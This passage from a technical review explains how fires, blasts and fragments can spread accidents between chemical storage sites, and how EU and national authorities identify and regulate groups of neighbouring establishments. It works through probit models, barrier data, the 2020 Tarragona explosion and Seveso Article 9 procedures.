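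*Agent-based model and simulation of mitigated domino scenarios in chemical tank farms* (Ovidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses typical values from earlier studies. The last column below is derived from the other two.

| Barrier | Failure on demand | Effectiveness | Chance that the tank stays unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireproof coating | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Foam and water system | 0.5% | 95.4% | 5.1% |
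| Water deluge | 4.3% | 100% | 4.3% |

The foam system almost always starts but sometimes doesn't do enough. The deluge, which sprays water over the tank, fails to start about one time in 23 but is assumed always to work once it starts. The coating scores best because nothing has to switch it on. Its zero holds only if the coating is intact, and the 100% for the deluge holds only if there is enough water for as long as the fire lasts.

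A deluge system lowers the probability of damage to the 5,000 m³ tank at 20 kW/m² from 52% to about 2%. Adding the foam system would lower it to roughly 0.1%, but only if the two systems fail independently. If both draw on the same water main, one broken pipe disables both, and 0.1% is far too low an estimate. Even undamaged systems can run short of water, as the firefighters did at Priolo.

Ovidi and colleagues also include outside emergency teams, with a 10% probability of failure on demand. They judge the teams' effectiveness by whether the tank can hold until the teams control the fire. The 2009 probit already allows for emergency response, so an analyst who multiplies its result by a separate factor for fire crews counts their effect twice.

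### What computer simulations have changed

The time-to-failure formulas can be worked out on a pocket calculator because they leave out most of the physics. Two kinds of simulation include more of it. The finite element method divides the tank wall into small pieces and calculates the temperature and stress in each. Computational fluid dynamics takes the same approach to the flame and the surrounding air. Chen and colleagues expect such simulations to be more accurate, but describe computational fluid dynamics as complex, slow and costly. A risk assessment may need to cover hundreds of fires, so engineers mostly use simulations to improve the simple formulas.

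In 2024, Amin and colleagues simulated 4,080 cases of atmospheric tanks heated by a pool fire, using a simplified model that other researchers had checked against finite element results. In every case the steel yielded before the wall could buckle. They then fitted a new formula that includes wall thickness and filling level as well as heat and volume. On their simulated cases, the new formula explained 99.9% of the variation in time to failure, with an average error of 8 seconds, compared with about 77% and 123 seconds for the older formula.

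This comparison is biased towards the new formula, because the same program produced both the cases used to fit it and the cases used to test it. It shows that the formula reproduces the simulation well, which is weaker evidence than a match with real fires would be.

In the formula fitted by Amin and colleagues, thickness affects the time to failure far more than filling level does, although they call both crucial. Doubling the thickness almost doubles the time, whereas raising the filling level from 20% to 80% changes it by less than 1%. Volume also has almost no effect for a given thickness.

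For the 5,000 m³ tank, the new formula gives nearly the same times as the old one if the wall is 5 mm thick. If the wall is 10 mm thick, the tank lasts about 27 minutes at 15 kW/m², 20 minutes at 20 kW/m² and 13 minutes at 30 kW/m². Putting these times into the 2009 probit lowers the probability of damage from 29% to 3% at 15 kW/m², from 52% to 10% at 20 kW/m² and from 82% to 32% at 30 kW/m². Real tanks are thinner at the top than at the bottom, so the true values may lie between the two sets.

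Another recent formula, which Yang and colleagues published in 2023 and Amin and colleagues reproduce, gives a higher probability of 45%, because it gives the same tank only 10.7 minutes at 15 kW/m². The probability for one tank in one fire therefore ranges from 3% to 45%, depending on the formula and the wall thickness. Much of that range comes from the thickness, which the tank's owner can look up but a neighbour assessing its own fire may not know.

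Fluid dynamics has been most useful for studying the effects of wind. Chen and colleagues describe a three-dimensional simulation of a burning pool of liquefied natural gas in which wind speed strongly affected the fire and the domino effects that could follow. Wind tilts the flame towards downwind tanks and away from upwind ones, so the downwind tanks receive more radiant heat. This stretches the danger zone downwind, so a fixed distance of 50 metres can be too short downwind and longer than necessary upwind.

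The time-to-failure formulas don't include wind, so analysts have to account for it when they calculate the heat on the target. Ricci and colleagues make the cautious assumption that the flame tilts in whichever way gives the most heat. Misuri and colleagues assume a wind of 5 metres per second, equally likely to blow from any direction. The wind assumption can matter as much as the choice of formula. If wind raises the heat on the 5,000 m³ tank from 15 to 20 kW/m², the tank's probability of damage, calculated with the 2009 method, rises from 29% to 52%.

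## How blast and flying fragments damage equipment on another site

A blast wave travels at least as fast as sound and crosses 100 metres in under a third of a second, so there is no time to cool or drain a tank in its path. Whether the accident spreads therefore depends on what was in place before the explosion, mainly the distance between the units, any blast wall between them and the strength of the target.

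### Peak overpressure

Engineers usually measure a blast by its peak overpressure, the most that the pressure in the wave rises above normal air pressure, which is about 101 kilopascals (kPa). An overpressure of 22 kPa pushes on each square metre of a tank wall as hard as a weight of about 2.2 tonnes. The thin wall of an atmospheric tank is designed mainly to resist the outward push of its contents, so a strong push from outside can buckle it.

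The damage a blast does depends on more than its peak overpressure. Salzano and Cozzani (2005), in *The analysis of domino accidents triggered by vapor cloud explosions*, also list the wave's dynamic pressure (the force of the moving air) and its duration. A longer-lasting wave can do more damage than a shorter one with the same peak. According to Necci, finite element simulation would be the correct approach, but it needs details of the explosion and the target that are hard to obtain. Most risk assessments therefore use the peak alone.

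### Thresholds and distances

Chen and colleagues list escalation thresholds of 22 kPa for atmospheric tanks and 20 kPa for pressurised vessels. For elongated equipment, such as distillation columns, the threshold is 31 kPa if the contents are flammable and 20 kPa if they are toxic. They give no threshold for small equipment.

To turn a threshold into a distance, an engineer needs the energy of the explosion. The usual formula is

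distance = R × (E / p)^(1/3),

where E is the energy in joules, p is normal air pressure in pascals, and R is a number that depends on the threshold and the type of explosion. Suppose a vapour cloud explodes with an energy of 100 gigajoules, roughly what two tonnes of propane release when they burn. The cube root comes to about 100 metres. With the values of R that Chen and colleagues list for vapour cloud explosions, the blast could spread the accident to pressurised vessels within 210 metres, atmospheric tanks within 175 metres and flammable elongated units within 135 metres. A different blast model, also in their table, shortens these distances to 180, 150 and 85 metres.

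All of these distances are longer than the 50 and 25 metres that the same table gives for lasting fires, so an explosion is more likely than a fire to reach a neighbour's equipment. But the distances grow only with the cube root of the explosion's energy, so doubling them takes eight times the energy.

Other authors have proposed blast thresholds from 7 to 70 kPa. Salzano and Cozzani (2012), in *Introducing External Hazard Factors in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, give two main reasons for such disagreement. Authors often don't specify the design of the equipment a threshold applies to, and they are vague about how much damage or leakage it takes to spread an accident. Damage can range from a pipe connection that shifts and drips to a tank that splits open.

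### What the probit models give at the thresholds

In 1975, Eisenberg and colleagues published the first probit model for blast, which used one formula for all equipment. *The quantitative assessment of domino effect caused by overpressure* (Cozzani and Salzano, 2004) replaced it with a separate formula for each of four classes of equipment. Each formula has the form Y = a + b ln(P), where P is the peak overpressure in pascals, and Y converts to a probability in the same way as for fire. The table gives the coefficients as Necci reports them. The last two columns are calculated from the formulas.

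| Equipment | a | b | Threshold | Probability of damage at the threshold | Overpressure for a 10% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric | −18.96 | 2.44 | 22 kPa | 67% | 11 kPa |
| Pressurised | −42.44 | 4.33 | 20 kPa | 0.0003% | 43 kPa |
| Elongated, flammable | −28.07 | 3.16 | 31 kPa | 35% | 23 kPa |
| Elongated, toxic | −28.07 | 3.16 | 20 kPa | 4% | 23 kPa |
| Small | −17.79 | 2.18 | none listed | – | 19 kPa |

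For an atmospheric tank at its threshold, the calculation is

Y = −18.96 + 2.44 × ln(22,000) = 5.44,

and Φ(0.44) is 67%. For a pressurised vessel at 20 kPa, Y is only 0.44, which means a probability of about 3 in a million. The two thresholds are almost the same pressure, yet the probabilities differ by a factor of about 250,000.

A single threshold for all equipment would therefore be too lax for some units and too strict for others. At 22 kPa, the models give a 67% probability of damage for an atmospheric tank, 16% for small equipment, 7% for an elongated unit and about 2 in 100,000 for a pressurised vessel. The separate thresholds in use for each class don't solve the problem either, because they correspond to different probabilities of damage. At 21 kPa, just below its threshold, an atmospheric tank still has a 63% probability of damage, compared with 29% for the 5,000 m³ tank at the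 heat threshold.

Part of the mismatch probably arises because the probits give the probability of damage regardless of how much escapes, while Salzano set the thresholds in *Threshold values for domino effects caused by blast wave interaction* (2004) by the level of damage or by the intensity of the release that follows. The two values for elongated equipment show that the contents matter, since a column is equally strong whether it holds something toxic or something flammable. A small leak from a pressurised vessel can be serious, which would justify a low threshold even for a strong vessel. A dent in a petrol tank may release nothing, so 67% probably overstates the chance that the accident spreads.

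The figure of 3 in a million is also unreliable because it comes from the far end of a steep curve, where there can be hardly any accident data. In 2008, Zhang Mingguang and Jiang Juncheng fitted new curves to the same damage data and obtained higher probabilities at low pressures and lower ones at high pressures. Their coefficients give a pressurised vessel at 20 kPa an 8% probability of damage, about 30,000 times the earlier figure. The change is much smaller for the other classes: an atmospheric tank at its threshold goes from 67% to 48%, and a flammable elongated unit from 35% to 44%. The choice of curve can therefore determine whether a weak blast counts as a risk to a neighbour's LPG vessel.

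In 2017, Mukhim and colleagues divided equipment more finely, into eleven classes, each with its own probit. This should reduce the error from treating different kinds of equipment as the same, but it also leaves fewer damage records for fitting each probit.

Chen and colleagues point out that these probits still leave out the vessel's wall thickness and material. The formulas in DIN 4119, an old German design standard for vertical atmospheric tanks, calculate the pressure at which the wall buckles from its thickness, the tank's diameter and the liquid level. Two tanks of the same class can therefore differ in strength, and a tank's strength can change with how full it is. The 2004 models also assume that the target is far from the explosion and that the blast is equally strong in every direction.

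### Fragments

When a vessel bursts, part of the energy throws pieces of it. BLEVEs cause most industrial accidents with flying fragments. Runaway reactions, in which a reactor produces heat faster than its cooling can remove it, also cause them.

Gubinelli and colleagues proposed a model in 2004 that breaks the damage from one fragment into four steps:

frequency of damage = f × P(fragment) × P(hit) × P(damage).

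Here f is the yearly frequency of the primary event, P(fragment) the probability that it produces the fragment, P(hit) the probability that the fragment hits the target, and P(damage) the probability that the hit causes damage. Suppose a vessel bursts once in 10,000 years, and the three probabilities are 80%, 5% and 50%. The fragment then damages the target once in 500,000 years on average. The analyst repeats this for every fragment and adds the results.

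Estimating the probability of a hit takes the most work. An analyst first estimates the energy of the explosion, which depends heavily on the operating conditions and on how full the vessel was. The analyst uses that energy to estimate the number of fragments and their starting speed, then works out which launch angles would bring a fragment down on the target and how likely those angles are. Since nobody can predict the angle or speed of a particular fragment, many studies use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws these values at random thousands of times and counts the hits.

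Researchers have paid less attention to what happens after a fragment hits. It can pierce the wall, stick in it or bounce off, and it can crush the wall even without piercing it. Most studies assume that every hit causes damage, which in the example would double the calculated frequency.

According to Chen and colleagues, the model also leaves out the chance of several fragments hitting one target together and any dependence between the steps. Leaving out dependence can make the result too low. Suppose half of all bursts are violent, with an 8% chance of hitting a distant tank and a 90% chance that a hit damages it. For the weaker half, the chances are 2% and 10%. Multiplying the averages, 5% and 50%, gives a 2.5% chance of damage. The true figure is 3.7%, because the bursts that are more likely to hit the tank are also more likely to damage it when they do.

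There is some evidence that the approach works. Later studies used data from 143 accidents in which vessels broke up to estimate the number of fragments and the directions in which they fly. Tugnoli and colleagues applied the resulting method to a 1993 accident at the Milazzo refinery in Sicily, and found that the actual outcome was among the model's more probable ones. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one accident.

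### The 300-metre rule

Chen and colleagues list 300 metres as a rule-of-thumb safety distance for fragments. At that distance, the probability of an impact is below 5% once an explosion has happened. The probability falls with distance because many fragments land short and a target further away takes up a smaller share of the directions in which fragments can fly.

The rule describes a single target, but a cluster can have many. If ten tanks beyond 300 metres each have a 2% chance of being hit, and the hits are independent, the chance that at least one is hit is about 18%.

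Heat and blast weaken steadily as they spread out, so beyond some distance they can't break a tank. A fragment loses some energy to air resistance, but the rest stays in one piece of metal and can still do serious damage where it lands. A fragment can also fly over a blast wall. Without air resistance, one launched at 45 degrees would need a speed of only 54 metres per second to travel 300 metres. Casson Moreno, Tugnoli and colleagues (2016), in *Escalation Scenarios Triggered by Thermal Explosions in Batch and Semi-Batch Reactors*, give speeds of up to 500 metres per second for fragments from industrial explosions. Some land more than a kilometre away. Fragments are therefore the escalation vector most able to cross a safety distance, though any one of them will probably miss other equipment.

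Casson Moreno and colleagues also collected 20 domino accidents that began with a runaway reaction, and fragments played a part in nine. At a pharmaceutical plant in Cork, Ireland, in 1993, debris from a reactor punctured storage tanks, and another explosion and fires followed. At Freeport in the United States in 2002, a bursting tank car threw a 134 kg part about 500 metres. Fragments can therefore reach a neighbouring site, but all 20 accidents stayed within one plant.

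### Tarragona, 14 January 2020

In Tarragona, Spain, a reactor exploded at IQOXE, which makes ethylene oxide, a flammable and toxic gas. According to Ara's *Chemical plants accident one year on*, an 800 kg piece of the reactor's base flew 2,400 metres, eight times the distance in the 300-metre rule. It hit a block of flats in the Torreforta neighbourhood and killed a man in his home.

Two workers also died. DNV (2021), a consultancy that investigated the accident, reported that one was in the control room and that the other died later of his injuries. Another 16 people were injured, according to Catalan News' *Five years after a reactor explosion in Tarragona, justice is still pending* (2025).

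A company spokesperson told the trade news service ICIS that the explosion had ignited a nearby storage tank (Lopez, 2020, *Explosion at reactor caused IQOXE’s blast, death toll rises to three*). If so, the accident was an internal domino effect. The surrounding chemical park, one of Spain's largest, was soon running normally again, so there is no sign of a second major accident at a neighbouring site. Luck must have played a part, since a piece of steel that can travel 2.4 km could have landed on another company's tank.

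Investigators disagree about the cause. The Sarrià Chemical Institute concluded that ethylene oxide could not have reacted so violently, and that the finished product had decomposed in the heat and exploded. Its report describes "a sudden, unexpected and unpredictable chemical reaction as yet unknown", and IQOXE accepts this explanation. DNV's consultants thought ethylene oxide could be responsible and pointed to a similar accident at Zwijndrecht in Belgium. The dispute affects the first term of the fragment model, because an operator can estimate the frequency of a known type of explosion but not of one nobody has seen before. It could also affect how a court judges the managers.

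In November 2023, prosecutors asked for a €900,000 fine for IQOXE and 11 years in prison for each of three former directors, including six years for reckless homicide, according to Catalan News' *Prosecutors request 11-year sentences for directors of chemical company* (2023). Tarragona's city council, a private prosecutor in the case, asked for slightly shorter sentences and a €9 million fine. The investigation took longer because the energy company Repsol sued, saying it had lost €50 million because IQOXE could not deliver ethylene oxide. Separate cases concern possible pollution and whether IQOXE was authorised to use the reactor. The defendants say they held all the necessary licences.

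In January 2025 the prosecutor's office expected the main trial that year or in early 2026. By 2026 the president of the Tarragona court hoped to hold it in 2027, according to Ebre Digital (2026). No court has therefore decided who, if anyone, was to blame.

The authorities have since improved the warning system by installing 14 sirens, introducing mobile phone alerts and putting a technician on duty around the clock. In June 2026 they switched on sensors that detect toxic leaks in the petrochemical area and the port, as the Catalan interior department had promised after the accident (Buigues, 2026, *Activats els sensors per detectar fuites tòxiques al polígon petroquímic*). These measures should help against a toxic cloud, which takes time to drift, but would do little against a fragment. Without air resistance, a piece of steel needs a launch speed of at least 153 metres per second to travel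 2,400 metres, and at that speed it lands after about 22 seconds.

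## How authorities identify groups of establishments that can set each other off

An operator usually knows what its own tanks could do to a neighbour, but may know little about what the neighbour stores. EU law therefore makes the competent authority, which receives information from both, responsible for identifying establishments that could set each other off.

### From Article 8 to Article 9

The 1982 proximity rule applied only to installations belonging to the same manufacturer. Article 8 of the 1996 directive was the first EU rule to cover neighbours with different owners. According to Amec Foster Wheeler's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), a consultants' study for the European Commission, the article required authorities to identify establishments, or groups of them, whose location, proximity and stocks of dangerous substances could make a major accident more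 likely or its consequences worse. It also required operators in an identified group to exchange information.

Article 9 of the 2012 directive replaced this rule. Its first paragraph requires the authority to identify all lower-tier and upper-tier establishments, or groups of them, whose geographical position, proximity and stocks may increase the risk or consequences of a major accident. The authority uses notifications from all operators and safety reports from upper-tier operators. It can also ask operators for more information or use what its inspectors find.

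Operators must describe their surroundings in their notifications, including neighbouring establishments if they have the details. If the authority knows more, the second paragraph of Article 9 requires it to pass on any information the operator needs for the purposes of that Article.

The third paragraph sets out the duties of operators in an identified group. They must exchange enough information for each to account for the overall hazard in its accident prevention policy, safety management system, safety report and internal emergency plan. They must also cooperate in informing the public and neighbouring sites not covered by the directive, and in supplying information to whoever prepares the external emergency plan, which covers the off-site response.

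Most of this was already in Article 8 of the previous directive. The 2012 directive added explicit references to inspections and requests for information, the authority's duty to pass on what it knows, and the duty to inform neighbouring sites that the directive doesn't cover. According to Larsen and colleagues, some authorities were already identifying groups through inspections in 2008, so the reference to inspections put an existing practice into law.

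The duty to inform other neighbours has two gaps. It applies only to operators in an identified group, and a single Seveso establishment beside an ordinary warehouse does not form one. Article 9 also does not oblige the warehouse to tell the Seveso operator what it stores. Both gaps would matter in a case like Rouen, where nobody has settled which of the two neighbouring sites the fire started on.

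Each member state has to choose its own distance, level of heat or blast, and method of calculation, because Article 9 does not specify them.

### The Italian procedure step by step

Italy put its criteria in an annex to the decree that brought the 2012 directive into national law. *The regulatory context* (Marrazzo, 2025) gives the legal definition of a domino effect as a sequence of causally linked major accidents that involves plants in different establishments and arises because an effect exceeds a damage threshold. A flood that wrecks two sites separately does not count. Nor would the burn from an oxygen bottle in Belgium in 2008, since each accident has to be major.

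*Criteria for the identification and management of domino effects* (Marrazzo and Ricchiuti, 2025) describes how the authority uses a map of establishments to draw up a list of domino groups.

The authority starts with the damage areas in the operators' documents. A damage area is the zone in which the heat, blast or other effect of an accident exceeds a set threshold. If a damage area from one establishment crosses the boundary of another, the first is a source and the second a receptor, and the two form a preliminary domino group. An establishment can be both a source and a receptor. If an operator's information is missing or incomplete, the authority assumes damage could reach 1,000 metres from the edge of the site. It puts all the establishments in an industrial park into one preliminary group without any calculation.

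The default distance is cautious for most fires and explosions. A vapour cloud would need more than 200 tonnes of burning propane to threaten a pressurised vessel 1,000 metres away, by the blast formula in the previous section. The default is less cautious for fragments, since the piece of reactor at Tarragona flew 2,400 metres. It also gives operators a reason to submit proper data, because the distance they calculate will usually be shorter.

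The authority then requires the operators in each preliminary group to share information and check whether a domino effect could really happen. Each operator has three tasks:

1. Find the vulnerable targets inside the damage area, such as tanks, large equipment and pipelines that contain toxic or flammable substances.
2. Estimate the probability that the heat or blast would damage each target, normally with a probit model. If specific data are missing, the operator can use approximate values from the technical literature.
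3. Compare the consequences of the whole chain with those of the first accident alone, for people, the environment and other equipment that could carry the accident further.

Operators must also report any special circumstances that could let an accident spread under milder conditions than the authority assumed.

Finally, the operators either declare that they have found no domino scenarios or send the authority a list of scenarios, with the frequency, consequences and preventive or protective measures for each. The authority uses the answers to decide on the definitive domino groups, in which a domino effect is actually possible. It can ask for more information later, for example when it assesses a safety report or when someone proposes a new plant in the area.

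In an invented example, a petrol depot, a chemical works and a small warehouse stand side by side. The depot's safety report shows that a tank fire would expose the edge of the chemical works to heat above the threshold, so the depot is a source and the works a receptor. The warehouse has not supplied any damage distances, so the default of 1,000 metres applies and makes it a source for both neighbours. All three therefore enter one preliminary group, which the second look can change.

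During the exchange, the warehouse operator shows that its only dangerous substance is a water pollutant that does not burn, and the authority removes the warehouse from the group. The chemical works reports that its nearest tank, a 5,000 m³ one, stands well back from the fence and would receive only 9 kW/m² of heat from a fire at the depot. By the 2009 method for atmospheric tanks, it would withstand that heat for about 24 minutes and have a 5% probability of damage. If the depot has such a fire once in 10,000 years, the accident would spread to the tank about once in 200,000 years.

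Authorities have to judge whether that is an actual possibility. Marrazzo and Ricchiuti give no probability or frequency below which a group can be dropped, so two authorities with identical figures could reach different decisions.

### What different thresholds mean in practice

The size of a damage area depends on the threshold used to draw it, and national thresholds differ. A French ministerial order of 29 September 2005 sets the thresholds for domino effects at 8 kW/m² and 20 kPa. Spain's Royal Decree 1196/2003, on emergency planning, uses 8 kW/m² and 16 kPa. An Italian decree of 9 May 2001, on land-use planning near hazardous sites, uses 12.5 kW/m² for lasting fires and 30 kPa.

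The figures in the table come from applying the probit models in the two previous sections to these values. The heat column is for the 5,000 m³ atmospheric tank, and the blast column is for atmospheric tanks in general.

| Country | Heat threshold | Probability of damage from heat | Blast threshold | Probability of damage from blast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 8 kW/m² | 3% | 20 kPa | 58% |
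| Spain | 8 kW/m² | 3% | 16 kPa | 37% |
| Italy | 12.5 kW/m² | 18% | 30 kPa | 88% |

All three countries are much stricter about heat than about blast. In Italy, a petrol tank just outside the 30 kPa line has almost a nine in ten chance of damage, but the threshold alone would not make its owner a receptor. The blast figures somewhat overstate the danger, because a dented tank may not leak. Even so, the gap is wide enough for an authority to miss neighbours that an explosion could reach.

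The choice of threshold also affects which establishments count as neighbours. Far from a fire, heat falls to 12.5 kW/m² at about four-fifths of the distance at which it falls to 8 kW/m². The same pair of establishments could therefore form a group under France's threshold of 8 kW/m² but not under Italy's of 12.5 kW/m².

Blast thresholds in the engineering literature range even more widely, from 7 to 70 kPa, because authors consider different equipment and degrees of damage. National thresholds also come from rules written for other purposes. In both France and Italy, the domino thresholds for a lasting fire are the same as those for severe lethal effects on people. This lets an authority use one map for both, but there is no physical reason why a steel tank should fail at the heat level that kills a person.

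The threshold for finding preliminary groups should be low, because one that is too high leaves out dangerous pairs of sites, and their operators then don't have to look at each other's tanks. A threshold that is too low includes some pairs that pose no danger to each other, but the operators can show this during the exchange.

### Britain and other countries

Britain has kept the domino rules it adopted as an EU member. Regulation 24 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) follows Article 9 closely, but joins geographical position, proximity and stocks with "or" instead of "and". Read literally, this would allow the authority to group two distant sites because of their stocks alone, which is very unlikely to be the intention.

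The British definition of domino effects is also much broader than the Italian one. It covers any increase in the risk or consequences of a major accident that results from one or more of the three factors, whether or not one accident causes another. Two neighbouring plants whose toxic clouds could drift over the same street might qualify in Britain even if neither could damage the other, because their combined consequences would be worse.

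The British authority can identify these groups from notifications, safety reports, inspections and the records that planning law requires on hazardous substances. According to Amec Foster Wheeler, the United Kingdom, Greece and Spain identify domino establishments when a site first applies for a permit, using the risk zones in their land-use planning policies. Problems are cheapest to fix at this stage, because changing a tank's planned position costs far less than moving the tank once it is built. Checks at the permit stage do not help with sites that were neighbours before the rules existed.

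Once the British authority has identified a group, it must give every operator the names and addresses of the others. The operators must tell neighbouring sites not covered by the regulations that they are close to a domino group and, in appropriate cases, give them suitable information. Article 9 is less specific, requiring only that operators cooperate in informing such sites.

Belgium and Italy distinguish establishments that could cause a domino effect from those that could suffer one. Belgium also arranges meetings where their operators discuss how to reduce the risk. Bulgaria and Cyprus encourage operators to exchange information in writing, which gives inspectors a record to check. France and Germany hold safety exercises for domino establishments and encourage shared alert systems. Lithuania reported that some neighbours communicate less readily because they compete for customers.

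### How many groups there are

In 2008, inspection authorities in 20 countries answered a survey before the meeting of inspectors in Norway. Fourteen had identified a total of 353 domino groups, according to Larsen and colleagues. Two had identified none, and others did not know or did not answer the question. By then the duty to identify such groups had applied for about nine years. A country with few hazardous sites may have none to identify, but Larsen and colleagues conclude that some authorities still had work to do.

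According to the summary of their report, 282 of the 353 groups, or about 80%, were in industrial parks. This looks like a mistake, because in the detailed results 282 is the number of industrial parks with Seveso establishments that the countries reported in answer to a different question. A park does not necessarily contain a domino group, and groups can also form elsewhere, for example among separate companies in a port. The survey therefore does not show what share of domino groups was in parks.

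More recent totals are hard to find, although member states have had to supply the figures. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 December 2014* (2014) set the questionnaire for their regular reports on the directive. The second question required each state to give the number of domino groups it had identified by the end of the reporting period. The European Commission summarised the answers for 2015 to 2018 in one report and those for 2019 to 2022 in another. Both reports have sections on emergency plans, public information, inspections and penalties, but neither has one on domino effects. The states' own reports are public, so a reader could look for the figures in the 28 national reports for the first period and the 27 for the second.

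States will not have to report the number in the next round. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/113* (2025) sets out a new form for the period from 2023 to 2026, which states must submit by 30 September 2027. Domino effects appear only in an optional remarks field, listed with safety reports, land-use planning and other subjects, and a state can still give its figure there.

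The Commission's stated aim was to make the information more accurate and comparable, and the number of groups was never very comparable. Ten establishments in a port could be one group or four, depending on how the authority divides them, and a country with a lower threshold will find more groups. The number of establishments in domino groups would have been a better measure, because it does not depend on how the authority divides them. But even a poor count could show that a country with many neighbouring establishments had identified no groups, which the Commission will now find harder to notice.

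### Inspecting one company at a time

Identifying a group has little value if inspectors then treat its members as separate sites. Of the 20 countries in the 2008 survey, 17 had industrial parks with Seveso establishments. The table shows how they answered some of Larsen and colleagues' questions. "Partly" covers answers such as "sometimes" and differences between regions.

| Question | Yes | No | Partly |
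|---|---|---|---|
| Do inspections cover the safety of the park as a whole? | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Must the establishments in a park analyse domino effects jointly? | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Must they prepare a joint risk assessment? | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Must they have a joint emergency plan? | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Does the authority consider domino effects between Seveso and other sites? | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Do inspections of Seveso sites include their non-Seveso neighbours? | 2 | 13 | 1 |

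Some of the positive answers described plans. For example, one of the two countries that said they required a joint risk assessment was waiting for a new law to take effect.

Inspecting companies separately keeps each one clearly responsible for its own site. One country refused joint safety reports for this reason and expected them to make enforcement harder. Another drew up three inspection plans for a site with three Seveso operators, and its inspectors said they still quickly noticed poor cooperation. Inspectors who work this way are less likely to notice a problem between the companies, such as a shared pipe rack that each operator believes another maintains. Inspectors named unclear responsibility for common installations as the most frequent gap in industrial parks.

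One country made domino effects a specific item in its inspections, while in another the inspectors had nothing to do with them. Some authorities mentioned a lack of criteria for deciding which establishments had to exchange data, and some operators did not accept that they belonged to a domino group. Records can also fall behind changes at industrial parks. When one owner sells parts of a site to several companies, an inspector may not know whether earlier findings still apply.

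By 2014 the situation had improved, judging by the states' own assessments. Several told the Commission that the domino rules were well established, and most said they knew which establishments the rules covered. But some of the same states also made less reassuring comments.

### The Swedish park where neighbours disagreed

Sweden reported on an industrial park in the north of the country with three upper-tier establishments and other installations relevant to domino effects. The park had storage facilities and pipelines, and large amounts of dangerous goods moved through it. The companies shared some facilities, but their safety cultures and levels of safety differed. The park set up a safety forum to get the companies to talk to each other, and the local authorities also presented their own risk analyses there.

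According to Amec Foster Wheeler, operators assessed their surroundings differently, and one might identify possible interactions with several neighbours while those neighbours identified no domino effects.

This disagreement does not always mean that someone has made a mistake. A large gas store may be able to destroy a small paint warehouse that could not harm it in return, and the warehouse's operator may have considered only what its own stock could do. But a domino effect needs a receptor as well as a source, so the warehouse is part of the scenario even if it can never start one. Different thresholds, wind assumptions or accident scenarios could also explain the disagreement.

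Whatever the reason, an authority that relied on the neighbours' reports would miss the group, but would see the contradiction if it compared all the reports. One country in the 2008 survey had a simple way to make such comparisons: operators that preferred not to analyse domino effects together each had to work out how their own installations could affect the others, and then they compared results.

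### What identification leaves out

The Italian procedure starts by considering two establishments at a time, a source and a receptor. This is manageable even in a large cluster, since ten establishments make 45 pairs. But it can miss damage that requires more than one source. Suppose one accident could start fires at two establishments, and each fire would put 8 kW/m² on a third company's tank. The heat from each fire is below the Italian threshold of 12.5 kW/m², so neither fire alone makes the third company a receptor, but together they would deliver 16 kW/m².

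If an accident at establishment A can reach B, and one at B can reach C, then an accident at A can affect C through B, even if it can't reach C directly. An authority can join these overlapping pairs into one group, which gives A and C a reason to talk, or keep them separate, in which case C may never learn about the hazard at A. Article 9 does not settle which approach to take.

The results also depend heavily on what operators report. The authority draws the first map from the damage areas they submit, and their calculations help decide which preliminary groups become definitive. An operator that leaves out its worst scenario makes its circle smaller, and the default of 1,000 metres does not correct this because it applies only where information is missing. The weakest data probably come from lower-tier establishments, which do not have to write safety reports. Authorities can ask for more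 information or send inspectors, but they first need some reason to doubt what the operator reported.

Once the authority has identified a group, Article 9 obliges the operators to exchange information and cooperate in passing it on. The most important limit is that the article does not set a maximum for the group's combined risk or require the members to reduce it together. The directive's general duty to take all necessary measures falls on each operator for its own establishment.

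Italy goes further than Article 9 by requiring an integrated safety study for any area with at least one domino group. According to Marrazzo, the study covers all the Seveso establishments, other significant sources of risk, the transport of dangerous substances by pipeline, road, rail and ship, and the people nearby. The rule that inspectors heard about in Norway in 2009 applied only if domino effects involved more than three sites. The study can lead to further safety measures, but Marrazzo does not mention a level of risk above which they become compulsory.

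A new company can therefore join a crowded park, send its neighbours all the right documents and still increase the danger to everyone there. The authority that grants planning permission is usually best placed to prevent this. At the meeting in Norway, inspectors said that planners seldom considered domino effects, and that most Seveso authorities had little control over the local procedures for deciding where a new high-risk site can go.

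## How an accident chain is followed through a cluster

Comparing establishments or tanks two at a time can miss accidents that spread only through a third unit. To find these, the analyst has to follow the accident from unit to unit.

### Why pairs are not enough

Suppose company A has two petrol tanks, A1 and A2, and company B has a tank, B1, on the other side of the fence. A1 catches fire and exposes B1 to 10 kW/m² of heat. This is below the usual escalation threshold of 15 kW/m², so an assessor who considers only A1 and B1 would assign B1 no risk from the fire.

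But A1 also heats A2, which has a 0.4 probability of failing and catching fire. A2 would put another 10 kW/m² on B1, again too little to matter by itself. With both tanks burning, B1 receives 20 kW/m² and has a 0.5 probability of failing. The chance that A1's fire reaches B1 is therefore

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2,

while the comparisons of A1 with B1 and of A2 with B1 both give zero.

A2's fire is at the first domino level and B1's failure is at the second, so an analysis that stops at the first level misses B1's failure. That failure is also a synergistic effect, meaning damage that several accidents cause together but none would cause alone. The accidents have to overlap in time. Fires can burn for hours, so their heat often adds up, but explosions are so brief that synergy rarely applies to them, according to *A Tutorial on Fire Domino Effect Modeling Using Bayesian Networks* (2021).

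Even 0.2 may be too low. If B1 is a 5,000 m³ atmospheric tank, the 2009 method gives it an 8% probability of damage from A1's fire alone, so the cases in which A2 survives add 0.6 × 0.08, or about 0.05, to that figure.

Company A could find this scenario by drawing a damage area for a fire at both of its tanks. If A2 belonged to a third company, neither tank's owner would have an obvious reason to draw a damage area for both.

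### Drawing the cluster as a graph

In 2007, Reniers and Dullaert proposed treating a whole industrial area as a graph. As Chen and colleagues describe it, each installation is a point, and an arrow runs from each installation to any other it could damage. Each arrow has a weight, calculated from safety distances, that represents the likelihood of escalation. Software then searches the graph for the installations most likely to start a chain or pass one on.

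This lets an analyst follow a chain through many levels, but each arrow still describes one pair. Neither A1 nor A2 could damage B1 alone, so no arrow would point to B1.

Khakzad and Reniers later ranked installations with measures from network analysis. An installation has high out-closeness if an accident there can reach the others in few steps, and high in-closeness if accidents elsewhere can reach it in few steps. It has high betweenness if it lies on many of the shortest routes between other installations.

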